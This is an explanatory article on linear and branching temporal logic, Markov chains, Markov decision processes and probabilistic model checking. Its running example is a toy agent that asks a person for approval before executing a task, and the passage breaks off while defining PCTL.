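# Probabilistic Linear Temporal Logic and Model Checking

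## What are temporal logic, Markov chains and model checking?

Model checking uses an algorithm to check whether a system behaves as its designers require. The algorithm takes a model of the system and a formula that states a requirement. The model lists the situations the system can be in and the moves between them. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, such as "the two lights are never green together" or "every request is eventually answered". The algorithm searches the model exhaustively to determine whether it satisfies the formula. Probabilistic model checking extends this to systems that involve chance, and its answer can be the probability that the formula holds.

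Researchers built the first probabilistic methods in the 1980s to check randomised algorithms, which make random choices and whose correctness is hard to judge by eye. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) sorted about 400 later applied papers by subject, including communication protocols, computer security, biochemical reactions, and safety-critical devices such as airbags and pacemakers. They also describe a recent move towards robots and other autonomous systems, where the aim is often to compute a controller that meets a specification instead of checking an existing controller.

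### An agent with one task

Take a software agent that has a single task to carry out and ought to ask a person for approval first. It starts in "work" and moves from there as follows (the numbers are made up):

| From | To |
|---|---|
| work | ask (0.9), execute (0.1) |
| ask | work (0.5, the person refuses), execute (0.5, the person approves) |
| execute | done (0.98), harm (0.02) |
| done | done (1) |
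| harm | harm (1) |

Each entry on the left is a *state*, a complete description, within the model, of how things stand at one moment. This view of programs goes back to Pnueli's 1977 paper *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, which describes a system by its set of states, a relation that fixes which states can follow which, and an initial state. Pnueli noted that this description also fits robots and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps. The steps need not take equal amounts of real time. A second or a weekend may pass between "ask" and "execute", and the model does not distinguish the two.

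An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The traffic light is green". "The traffic light is either green or red" is not atomic, because its truth depends on two simpler statements. In a realistic model, many atomic propositions are true in the same state. For example, a car can be below the speed limit, clear of obstacles and at a checkpoint. The agent needs only five, each named after the one state in which it is true.

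A *run* is one infinite sequence of states that the system can go through. Runs are infinite because Pnueli had operating systems in mind, which answer requests for as long as the machine is on and don't normally halt. By convention, a system that does stop, such as an agent that does one task, repeats its final state forever. That is why "done" and "harm" lead back to themselves in the table, and why one run of the agent is work, ask, execute, done, done, done and so on.

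### Linear temporal logic

LTL (linear temporal logic) is a logic whose formulas are true or false of a single run. A formula starts from atomic propositions and combines them with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), together with four temporal operators. To define these, number the positions of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on. An atomic proposition is true at position i if it is true in the state at that position, the connectives have their usual meaning, and the rest is this:

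| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some position j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every position j ≥ i |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Only X and U are strictly needed, because F and G can be defined from U. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does. Many authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

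People misread LTL's definitions even though they fit in a small table. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a team at Brown University tested learners and researchers on LTL formulas in three written surveys and a talk-aloud round over two years, and found several misconceptions. The "until" operator, U, is easy to misread. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares two readings of x U y. In the first, x holds until y becomes true; in the second, x must also turn false at that moment. Only the first matches the definition, which doesn't constrain x from position j, where y holds, onwards. One of the paper's examples is "no cookie until the homework is done". A child who finishes the homework and still takes no cookie satisfies the formula, but a child who never does the homework violates it even without taking a cookie, because U requires its right-hand side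 to become true at some point.

It is also easy to forget that a formula is evaluated at position 0. The formula "work", with no temporal operator, is true of every run of the agent because every run starts in the work state, and it places no condition on later positions. A condition that must hold throughout the run needs the operator G, as in "G work".

Operators can be nested, and two combinations are very common. G F p is true when every position is followed by one where p holds, so p recurs infinitely often, though possibly with long gaps. F G p is true when p holds at every position from some point on. F G p implies G F p, but the converse is false, since a run that alternates forever between "work" and "ask" satisfies G F ask but not F G ask. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use G F for a robot that must keep returning to one region of its map, and F G for a system that must settle at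 an operating point and stay there. A third pattern, G(request → F grant), expresses Pnueli's example of a correct operating system, in which every request is eventually granted.

Here are four requirements that somebody might place on the agent:

- G ¬harm: the agent never does harm.
- F done: the agent eventually completes the task.
- ¬execute U ask: the agent asks at least once, and does not execute before it has asked.
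- F(ask ∧ X execute): the execution was approved. At some position the agent is asking, and at the very next one it is executing, which in this model happens only if the person agreed.

The last two sound alike in English. They come apart on a run in which the agent asks, receives a refusal, goes back to work and then executes regardless:

| Run | G ¬harm | F done | ¬execute U ask | F(ask ∧ X execute) |
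|---|---|---|---|---|
| work, ask, execute, done, … | true | true | true | true |
| work, ask, work, execute, done, … | true | true | true | false |
| work, execute, done, … | true | true | false | false |
| work, ask, execute, harm, … | false | false | true | true |
| work, ask, work, ask, … for ever | true | false | true | false |

### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Verification researchers separate the two partly because they are proved differently. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while to prove liveness, one needs a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

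*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) replaces the slogans with definitions based on whether a finite prefix of a run can rule out satisfying a property. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates it. G ¬harm is a safety property because any run that violates it has such a prefix, ending at the first "harm". A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. F done is a liveness property because "done" can still come next after any finite sequence of states.

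These definitions cover all sequences of states, including sequences that a given model cannot produce. In the agent's model, a run that has reached "harm" will never reach "done", so an observer who knows the model can already conclude that F done is false for that run. F done is still a liveness property, because the classification depends on the formula and not on the model.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, ¬execute U ask is not a safety property, because a sequence that stays in "work" forever violates it, but no prefix of that sequence proves the violation. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation of the prefix work, execute can satisfy it. It is the conjunction of a safety property (no execution before the first question) and a liveness property (a question eventually comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property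 is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction matters when someone turns an English rule into a formula. "The agent may execute only with approval" could become F(ask ∧ X execute), which is a liveness property, or G(work → X ¬execute), a safety property that forbids the direct step from "work" to "execute". The two formulas agree on all of the agent's runs that include an execution. They disagree only on the last run in the table, where the agent asks for ever and the person refuses for ever. That run violates the first formula and satisfies the second, and the English rule doesn't specify whether it is acceptable.

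### Markov chains and the probability of a run

With the probabilities in its table, the agent is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Formally, a Markov chain consists of a set S of states, an initial state, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ for each pair of states, and a labelling that lists the atomic propositions true in each state. The probabilities out of any one state add up to 1.

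The next state depends only on the current one, so anything the system needs to remember must be part of the state. After a refusal, the agent returns to "work" and asks again with probability 0.9, just as it did the first time. Modelling an agent that grows impatient after three refusals requires more states, such as "work, no refusals yet" and "work, one refusal".

The probability of a finite prefix is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For the prefix work, ask, work, execute, harm, in which the agent receives a refusal, goes ahead regardless and does harm, it is

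0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0009,

or nine in ten thousand.

LTL formulas, though, are true of infinite runs rather than prefixes, and multiplying the transition probabilities along an infinite run often gives 0. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a three-state chain in which one trip round a certain loop has probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The run that goes round this loop forever has probability 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 and so on, which is 0. If a chain never settles into a fixed pattern, every one of its infinite runs can have probability 0, just as any exact infinite sequence of coin tosses does. The probability of a set of runs then can't be found by adding up the probabilities of the individual runs.

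The remedy is to give probabilities to sets of runs. For a prefix ρ, the *cylinder* of ρ is the set of all runs that begin with ρ, and its probability is the probability of ρ. The complement of a set with probability p has probability 1 − p, and the probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. By a standard theorem, there is exactly one consistent way to extend the probabilities of the cylinders to all measurable sets, which are the sets one can build from cylinders by complements and countable unions. Some sets of runs are not measurable and have no probability, so one has to prove that the runs satisfying an LTL formula always form a measurable set.

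The set of runs that satisfy an LTL formula is always measurable. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) credits this result to a 1985 paper by Moshe Vardi. The proof considers the set of runs on which a formula φ is true at position i, and works up from the smallest formulas. If φ is an atomic proposition, the set is a union of cylinders, one for each prefix that reaches position i in a state where φ is true. Negation takes a complement, and conjunction takes an intersection, which complements and unions can express. X φ at position i is φ at position i + 1. The set for φ U ψ is a union over every possible position j for ψ, and each set in the union is an intersection of finitely many sets covered by earlier steps. Each step produces a measurable set, so every LTL formula has a well-defined probability on a Markov chain. For example, the set for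 F(ask ∧ X execute) is the union of the cylinders of all prefixes that end with the agent's first step from "ask" to "execute".

### Choices and policies

Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to a step. The agent's developers may not know how often it will ask, or they may be free to decide. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) can model such steps. In each state, someone or something chooses an available action, and the system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Forejt and colleagues' tutorial uses the running example of a system with two ways of doing a task. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a failure state that the system can leave only through a reset.

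Choices in an MDP can represent a controller's decisions, the behaviour of an unknown environment, or the order in which parallel components take their turns. The agent becomes an MDP if "work" offers two actions, one leading to "ask" and the other to "execute", instead of the fixed probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. One could also model the person's answer as a choice.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Older papers call it a scheduler, or an adversary because an opponent may make the choices. A policy may use the whole history of the run so far, and it may choose actions at random. For example, "Ask until the first refusal, then execute" is a policy that needs memory. "Ask with probability 0.9, otherwise execute" works without memory and turns the agent's MDP back into the Markov chain in the table.

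Under any fixed policy, an MDP behaves like a Markov chain, because only chance remains once the rule for choosing is settled. If the policy uses memory, the states of that chain are histories, and there may be infinitely many of them. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that with a memoryless policy, the chain needs no more states than the MDP. The probability that an MDP satisfies a formula therefore depends on the policy, and the lowest and highest values are usually the ones of interest.

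### The model-checking problem

*Turing Lecture*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, defines the classical model checking problem, without probabilities, as deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite model. An LTL formula is true at a state if every run from that state satisfies it. CTL, a different temporal logic, can also express that some run satisfies a property. If the formula is false, most model checkers print a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement. Clarke considered this feature impossible to overrate, and some engineers use model checking only for the counterexamples, since they show where a design goes wrong.

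A classical model checker reports that the agent fails all four requirements, because one bad run is enough to violate a requirement and each column of the table of runs contains at least one "false". For G ¬harm, the checker might return the run work, execute, harm as a counterexample. These verdicts are correct but of little help in deciding whether to deploy the agent, because an agent that did harm one time in a billion would get the same ones.

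A probabilistic model checker takes a Markov chain or an MDP in place of the plain model. It can return the probability that a run satisfies the formula (on an MDP, the lowest or highest probability over all policies), or it can compare that probability with a threshold and return yes or no. A single harmful run no longer determines the result, because the checker uses the combined probability of all harmful runs. The result holds only for the model, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress about formal guarantees in general. If the real agent does harm in one execution out of ten, but the table has one in fifty, the checker's result will be correct for the model and wrong for the agent.

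## How did Pnueli's logic become something a program can check?

Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for proofs written by hand. His 1977 paper reduces most of what people mean by program correctness to two kinds of statement. An *invariance* states that a condition holds in every state the program can reach, as in G p. An *eventuality* states that whenever one condition arises, another eventually follows, as in G(p → F q).

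An invariance is a safety property, so its proof needs a condition that every step preserves. One of Pnueli's examples has a producer that puts items into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out, and the two must never be at the buffer together. They share a counter called MUTEX, which starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0. Each process subtracts 1 before it goes to the buffer and adds 1 when it leaves. The proof rests on the equation

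m₁ + m₂ + MUTEX = 1,

where m₁ is 1 while the producer is at the buffer and 0 otherwise, and m₂ is the same for the consumer. Every step preserves the equation, and if both processes were at the buffer, MUTEX would have to be −1.

Checking that each step preserves the equation is routine, but somebody has to think of the equation first. The requirement "never both at the buffer" is too weak to use in its place. It holds even in a state where the producer is at the buffer and MUTEX is still 1, and from that state the consumer could go in too. Proving that something eventually happens takes more invention. For a small two-process mutual exclusion algorithm, Pnueli's proof that a waiting process eventually gets its turn needs three lemmas and a case analysis of where the other process might be.

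Pnueli knew that the number of cases could grow exponentially. But he argued that a programmer who wrote a program and believes it works can't have considered exponentially many cases, so there must be a few reasons why it works, and a good proof method helps make them rigorous. In practice, however, even a short program could require a long proof, and proofs of large programs were too hard to construct, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in their Turing lecture, *Model Checking* (2009).

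Near its end, Pnueli's paper also describes a way to decide whether a temporal formula holds for a system with finitely many states, without looking for a proof. To check G(p → F q), one deletes every state where q is true, then looks for a path through the remaining states from a reachable p-state to a cycle. (Pnueli also discards runs on which some process never gets a turn.) For the agent and the formula G(ask → F execute), the procedure deletes "execute" and finds the loop between "work" and "ask", so the formula is false. For arbitrary formulas, Pnueli sketches a comparison of two automata but gives no running time, and the rest of the paper is about the proof system.

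### Searching the model

Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, a paper first presented in 1981, based verification entirely on search. An algorithm works out in which states of a finite model a formula is true, without anyone having to find an invariant. Queille and Sifakis (1982), in *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR*, independently arrived at essentially the same idea, with a slightly weaker logic.

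The idea caused confusion at first. Logicians of the time mostly studied satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in at least one model. Truth in a given model already had a definition and did not seem like an interesting problem. Many also doubted that the method could work in practice.

Clarke and Emerson's logic was CTL (computation tree logic). A CTL formula is true or false in a state, depending on the runs that start there. CTL uses the same temporal operators as LTL, but each one must have a quantifier directly in front of it, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". Whether a formula is true depends only on which steps are possible, not on their probabilities. Here are some CTL formulas and the states of the agent in which they are true.

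| Formula | Reading | True in |
|---|---|---|
| EX harm | some next state is "harm" | execute, harm |
| EF done | some run reaches "done" | work, ask, execute, done |
| AF execute | every run reaches "execute" | execute |
| EG ¬execute | some run never reaches "execute" | work, ask, done, harm |
| AG ¬harm | no run reaches "harm" | done |
| E[¬ask U execute] | some run reaches "execute" with no question before it | work, execute |

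In "work", AF execute is false because the person may refuse forever, and the last formula is true because the agent can skip the question.

### The labelling algorithm

A CTL formula is true or false in each state, and so are its subformulas, so an algorithm can evaluate the innermost subformulas first. The algorithm in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, starts with the subformulas of length 1, the atomic propositions, and labels each state with those that are true in it. It then handles the subformulas of length 2, and so on up to the whole formula, so that when it reaches a subformula, it has already labeled the states for that subformula's parts.

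The connectives and X need only a look at a state's own labels or those of its successors. "Until" and "always" concern whole runs, and the algorithm handles them through equations. Some run from a state reaches "done" if the state is "done" or if one of its successors has such a run:

EF done = done ∨ EX EF done.

The set of states where EF done holds is a set Z that satisfies Z = done ∨ EX Z. Logicians call such a set a *fixed point*, since applying the right-hand side to Z gives Z back. In the agent's graph this equation has exactly two solutions. One is {work, ask, execute, done}, the correct answer. The other is the set of all five states, which includes "harm" only because its sole successor, "harm" itself, is in the set, even though "done" can never be reached from there. "Eventually" and "until" therefore need the smallest solution, the *least fixed point*. The algorithm finds it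 by starting from the empty set and applying the right-hand side until nothing changes.

"Always" uses the largest solution instead. AG φ satisfies Z = φ ∧ AX Z, and the largest solution is the right one because a state should stay in the set unless something rules it out. The algorithm starts from all states and removes those that fail.

The formula AG EF done needs both. It states that wherever the agent gets to, it could still complete the task. The algorithm first computes the set for EF done and then uses the result as φ in the equation for AG φ:

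| Round | EF done (growing) | AG EF done (shrinking) |
|---|---|---|
| start | no states | all five states |
| 1 | done | work, ask, execute, done |
| 2 | done, execute | work, ask, done |
| 3 | done, execute, work, ask | done |
| 4 | no change | no change |

In the right-hand column, "harm" is removed first because "done" can't be reached from it. "Execute" is removed next because it can lead to "harm", and then "work" and "ask" are removed because they can lead to "execute". The initial state, "work", ends without the label AG EF done, so the agent fails the requirement.

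There can be as many rounds as states, and each round may go through the whole graph. Clarke and Emerson's original algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the size of the model. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla removed the square. For E[φ U ψ], their algorithm starts from the states labelled ψ and follows the steps of the model backwards through states labelled φ, so that it deals with each step only once. For E[¬ask U execute] it starts at "execute", steps back to "work", and doesn't step back to "ask", where ¬ask is false. For A[φ U ψ] it uses a depth-first search with the same economy. The total time is proportional to

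length of the formula × (number of states + number of steps).

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla tried their program on the alternating bit protocol, a method for sending messages over a channel that may lose or garble them. The sender attaches a control bit to each message so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. The model had 251 states, and three CTL formulas required sending and receiving to alternate correctly. The program found all three false, because the model included runs on which the channel garbles the same message every time the sender repeats it. No protocol could work over such a channel, so the result was little help in judging this one.

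The natural remedy is to require correctness only on *fair* runs, on which certain conditions hold infinitely often. CTL cannot express "on all fair runs, q eventually holds", so the three researchers changed the quantifiers A and E to range over fair runs only, and extended the algorithm to match. With the unfair runs excluded, all three formulas were true. The agent has a similar run, on which the person refuses for ever. A classical checker treats this run like any other unless the user excludes it, whereas in the Markov chain it has probability 0.

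### Checking LTL with automata

Labelling states doesn't work for LTL, because parts of an LTL formula may not have a truth value in a state. In the earlier formula G(ask → F execute), the subformula F execute is true of some runs from the state "ask" and false of others. An LTL checker therefore can't label that state with a single truth value for F execute, and has to keep track of runs instead.

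Lichtenstein and Pnueli published an algorithm for this in 1985. A year later, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986), Vardi and Wolper described an automata-based algorithm that they considered much simpler and cleaner. A *Büchi automaton* is a finite automaton that reads an infinite run, one state at a time, and accepts it if the automaton visits one of its own accepting states infinitely often. The automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible moves for the same input. It then accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves meets this condition.

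For every LTL formula there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. To check a requirement, the model checker builds the automaton for its negation, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. It then determines whether the model has such a run.

Take the requirement that every question eventually leads to an execution, G(ask → F execute). Its negation is F(ask ∧ G ¬execute): at some point the agent asks, and from then on it never executes. An automaton with two states, 0 and 1, is enough:

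- It starts in state 0, where it may stay whatever it reads. When it reads "ask", it may move to state 1 instead.
- In state 1 it stays as long as it does not read "execute". If it does read "execute", it has no move, and that attempt fails.
- State 1 is the accepting state.

The move to state 1 represents a guess that the current question will never lead to an execution. If the run contains such a question, one of the automaton's possible sequences of moves enters state 1 at that question and stays there forever.

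The next step is to combine the model with the automaton to form their *product*. Each state of the product pairs the agent's current state with the automaton's state just before it reads the agent's state.

| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| (work, 0) | (ask, 0), (execute, 0) |
| (ask, 0) | (work, 0), (execute, 0), (work, 1), (execute, 1) |
| (execute, 0) | (done, 0), (harm, 0) |
| (done, 0) | (done, 0) |
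| (harm, 0) | (harm, 0) |
| (work, 1) | (ask, 1), (execute, 1) |
| (ask, 1) | (work, 1), (execute, 1) |
| (execute, 1) | none |

A run of the agent violates the requirement if it corresponds to an infinite path through the product that visits accepting pairs, those with a 1, infinitely often. Since the product is finite, such a path exists exactly when some accepting pair is reachable from the initial pair and lies on a loop. Here (work, 1) is such a pair. The path goes from (work, 0) to (ask, 0) to (work, 1), and then alternates between (ask, 1) and (work, 1). The agent's states along this path give the counterexample work, ask, work, ask, and so on. Every violated LTL formula has a counterexample with a finite beginning followed by a loop, so a program can print it even though the run is infinite.

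Negating the formula before building the automaton avoids having to complement a Büchi automaton, which is computationally demanding. If the automaton were built for the requirement itself, checking that it accepts every run of the model would mean looking for runs it rejects, and so complementing it. Vardi points out in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* that this route is doubly exponential, whereas negating the formula adds only one symbol.

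The remaining cost comes from the translation. While the automaton reads a run, it has to keep track of which subformulas the rest of the run must satisfy, and n subformulas have 2ⁿ different subsets. In the worst case, the number of automaton states therefore grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The product has at most as many pairs as the number of model states times the number of automaton states, and a depth-first search for the cycle takes time linear in the size of the product. Altogether, checking a model M against a formula φ takes time proportional to

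|M| × 2^O(|φ|),

where |M| and |φ| are the sizes of the model and the formula, and O(|φ|) stands for at most a constant times |φ|. Doubling the model doubles the bound, while adding a few operators to the formula can do the same. Lichtenstein and Pnueli, whose algorithm has a bound of the same kind, argued that this is tolerable because models are huge and formulas usually short.

A faster algorithm for long formulas is unlikely. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that checking LTL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all those problems, including every problem in NP. In practice, the checker can save memory by generating pairs of the product only as the search needs them, and it may find a counterexample after building only a small part of the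 product.

### Linear against branching time

LTL is a *linear-time* logic because its formulas describe single runs, each a sequence of states. CTL is a *branching-time* logic because its formulas describe the tree of all possible futures of a state. Many requirements can be written in either logic. For example, G ¬harm is equivalent to AG ¬harm, and G(ask → F execute) is equivalent to AG(ask → AF execute). But each logic can also express properties that the other cannot.

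The LTL formula F G p, "from some point on, p always holds", has no equivalent in CTL. The obvious candidate, AF AG p, is too strong, as the agent example shows. Let p be ¬execute. Every run of the agent satisfies F G ¬execute, because the agent executes at most once. AF AG ¬execute requires every run to reach a state *from which execution is no longer possible*. On the run where the person refuses forever, the agent never executes, but execution remains possible throughout. So the LTL formula is true in "work", but the CTL formula is false.

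In the other direction, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis give the CTL formula AG EF start, which states that the system can always be restarted and which LTL can't express. We can see why in the agent model. If we remove "harm", every execution succeeds, and AG EF done is true in "work". An LTL formula φ with the same meaning would be true of every run from "work", including the one that alternates between "work" and "ask" forever. If we also remove the steps into "execute", that run is the only one left, so φ is still true. But "done" is now out of reach, so AG EF done is false, and φ can't have the same meaning. Deleting steps from a model never makes a true LTL formula false, because the formula describes only what happens on every run, not what else could have happened.

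A draft of the Turing lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis names Lamport, Pnueli, Vardi and Wolper as leading proponents of linear-time logic, and Clarke, Emerson, Sifakis and Sistla as supporters of branching-time logic.

Supporters of branching-time logic argued that designers want to specify what is possible, and that a language that can't express a requirement is useless for it, whatever its other merits. LTL cannot even express the opposite of its own requirements. For example, G ¬harm is false at a state when some run from there reaches "harm", but no LTL formula is true at exactly those states. An LTL checker still detects them by reporting that G ¬harm fails. Supporters also argued that branching-time logic was faster to check. In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla ruled out a linear-time logic for their tool because any checker for it must have high complexity.

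Defenders of linear time answer that people think in terms of runs and find CTL hard to read. In LTL, X F p and F X p mean the same thing, but in CTL, AX AF p and AF AX p do not, and few engineers could say offhand how they differ. LTL also needs no special semantics for fairness. To require that q eventually holds only on runs where p recurs, one can write G F p → F q. LTL also works well with testing, since a single simulated run can violate an LTL formula, whereas a CTL formula may depend on branches that the simulation didn't take.

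Speed is a weaker argument for CTL than it looks. The labelling algorithm is linear in the formula only because CTL forbids combinations such as A[F G p]. When Clarke, Emerson and Sistla allowed them, model checking became PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. The resulting logic, CTL*, allows any LTL formula after a quantifier and contains both LTL and CTL. Emerson and Lei later showed how to check it within the same overall time bound as LTL. In the hardware industry, IBM based its specification language Sugar on CTL, Intel based ForSpec on LTL, and the industry standard PSL includes features of CTL*.

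### The 2007 Turing Award

Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their part in founding model checking. In their lecture, published two years later, they describe verification as routine for many large systems, including circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Emerson finds it somewhat surprising that automated search works so well where manual proof had failed. He gives both technical and organisational reasons. The method runs automatically and can find bugs as well as confirm correctness, which matters because most programs contain errors. A separate team can also apply it while the developers continue with the design.

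Clarke's part of the lecture is about *state explosion*, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components or variables. If n components have m states each, the whole system may have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion. A checker that stores every state separately can handle about a million. Binary decision diagrams, abstraction refinement and bounded model checking had pushed the limit far beyond that for many practical systems, but Clarke expected state explosion to remain the main obstacle because it is unavoidable in the worst case.

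The problems that Sifakis lists would remain even with unlimited computing power. One is building a model faithful enough that whatever holds in the model also holds in the real system. This is fairly easy for hardware, because a program can derive the model from the circuit description. Modeling software first requires a precise definition of what the programming language means. In 2009, nobody knew how to build equally faithful models of systems that combine hardware and software.

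Another difficulty is knowing whether the list of requirements is complete. An algorithm can detect requirements that contradict each other, but researchers had not even agreed on what completeness means. The agent could satisfy every formula its developers wrote and still do something unacceptable that none of the formulas covers. Attempts to verify a system from its parts also disappointed Sifakis. The usual approach proves a property of each component under assumptions about the rest, and finding suitable assumptions may take as much work as checking the whole system. Clarke listed probabilistic model checking among the work still to do.

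## What do the probabilistic temporal logics say?

Classical model checking requires a property to hold on every run, which is too strict for a system that behaves randomly. A fair coin tossed forever could land tails every time, so "heads eventually comes up" fails on that run, even though the run has probability 0. Similarly, F execute fails on the run where the agent gets refusals forever, which also has probability 0. In each round, the agent asks and gets a refusal with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the probability that it still hasn't executed after ten rounds is 0.45¹⁰, or about 0.0003. This probability approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows.

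Fairness conditions can exclude such runs, but someone has to work out the right conditions. With a logic for Markov chains, we can instead ignore any set of runs with probability 0.

### Satisfaction with probability 1

Lehmann and Shelah (1982), in *Reasoning with time and chance*, generalised linear-time logic in this way. The only probability in their formulas is 1, so a formula can require that something happens *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, but not that it happens with probability 0.9. They recommended the logic for properties that don't depend on the exact probabilities of a program's random draws. F execute is such a property of the agent, because the agent still executes almost surely if we replace its probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 by any other numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

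On a finite Markov chain, whether a formula holds almost surely depends only on which steps are possible. On an infinite chain the numbers can matter. Suppose the agent always asks before executing, and the person approves the first question with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. This model needs a new state for every question. Approval is possible each time, yet the probability that it never comes is

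3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

If the person approved every question with probability 1/4, approval would come almost surely.

An infinite model can behave differently from a finite one even if its transition probabilities don't shrink towards 0. For example, an agent might start out needing one signature. At each step it either obtains a signature, with probability 1/3, or discovers that it needs one more, with probability 2/3. It can always still finish, but the number of missing signatures tends to grow, and with probability 1/2 the agent never finishes. Different formulas are therefore valid for different classes of models, and Lehmann and Shelah gave three complete axiom systems, one for all models, one for finite models, and one for models with bounded transition probabilities.

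Hart and Sharir followed in 1984 with two branching-time logics, PTL_f and PTL_b, in *Probabilistic Propositional Temporal Logics*. PTL_f is for finite models and suits sequential programs. PTL_b is for infinite models whose transition probabilities never fall below some positive number, and suits concurrent programs. A concurrent program's model can be infinite because the order in which its processes take turns can depend on the whole history. Its transition probabilities still have a positive lower bound, because a finite program contains only finitely many probabilities.

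Requiring a property to hold with probability 1 makes sense for a randomised algorithm that has to terminate, but it is too strict for most of what people want from the agent. The agent satisfies G ¬harm with probability 0.98, so it fails this standard. Later logics therefore put a numerical bound on the probability, as in P≥0.98[G ¬harm].

### What "probabilistic LTL" means

Researchers have added probabilities to LTL in several ways, and the name "probabilistic LTL" can refer to more than one of them. The simplest version puts a single bound on the probability of an ordinary LTL formula. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen et al., 2012) uses this version to test whether a slot-machine model learned from observations behaves like the original. Its formulas have the form P⋈r[φ], where φ is an LTL formula, r is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ is ≥, ≤ or =. A Markov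 chain satisfies the formula if the probability of φ meets the bound, and an MDP satisfies it if the bound is met under every policy.

Because a probability bound must hold under every policy, an MDP can fail to satisfy both a bound and what looks like its negation. In the MDP version of the agent, where "work" offers a choice between asking and executing, the formula ¬execute U ask has probability 1 under the policy that always asks and 0 under the policy that executes at once. So the MDP satisfies neither P≥0.5[¬execute U ask] nor P<0.5[¬execute U ask].

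Other logics combine several bounds in one formula, for example

P≥0.95[F done] ∧ P≤0.03[F harm],

or do arithmetic with probabilities, as in P[F done] ≥ 40 × P[F harm], which requires the agent to finish at least 40 times as often as it does harm. On a Markov chain, a conjunction of bounds adds little, because a checker can test each bound separately. On an MDP, it matters whether a single policy has to meet all of them.

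A third family of logics replaces true and false with numerical values. *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic* (Faella, Legay and Stoelinga, 2008) presents one such logic, QLTL, in which each atomic proposition has a value between 0 and 1 in each state, and each formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, F φ takes the supremum of φ's values along the run, and G φ takes the infimum. The value of a formula on a Markov chain is its expected value over all runs. If a proposition "damage" has value 0.3 in the state "harm" and 0 elsewhere, then F damage has value 0.3 on the 2% of runs that reach "harm", and its value on the chain is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If every proposition has value 0 or 1 in every state, a formula's expected value is the probability that a run satisfies it in ordinary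 LTL.

Faella and colleagues worried that yes-or-no answers are fragile. The agent only just satisfies P≥0.98[G ¬harm], so raising its probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.0201 changes the answer from true to false, even though such numbers usually come from measurements or educated guesses. Both an expected value and the probability itself would barely change, so reporting the probability avoids much of this problem without a new logic.

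From here on, "probabilistic LTL" means an LTL formula with a single outer probability bound. If the model is an MDP, the bound must hold for every policy.

### PCTL

Hansson and Jonsson's PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), published in 1994, starts from CTL instead. It replaces the quantifiers A and E by bounds on probability. As in CTL, every temporal operator needs its own quantifier directly in front of it. The grammar has two kinds of formula:

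- State formulas, true or false in a state: φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | P⋈r[Φ]
- Run formulas, true or false of a run: Φ ::= X φ | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ U≤k φ₂

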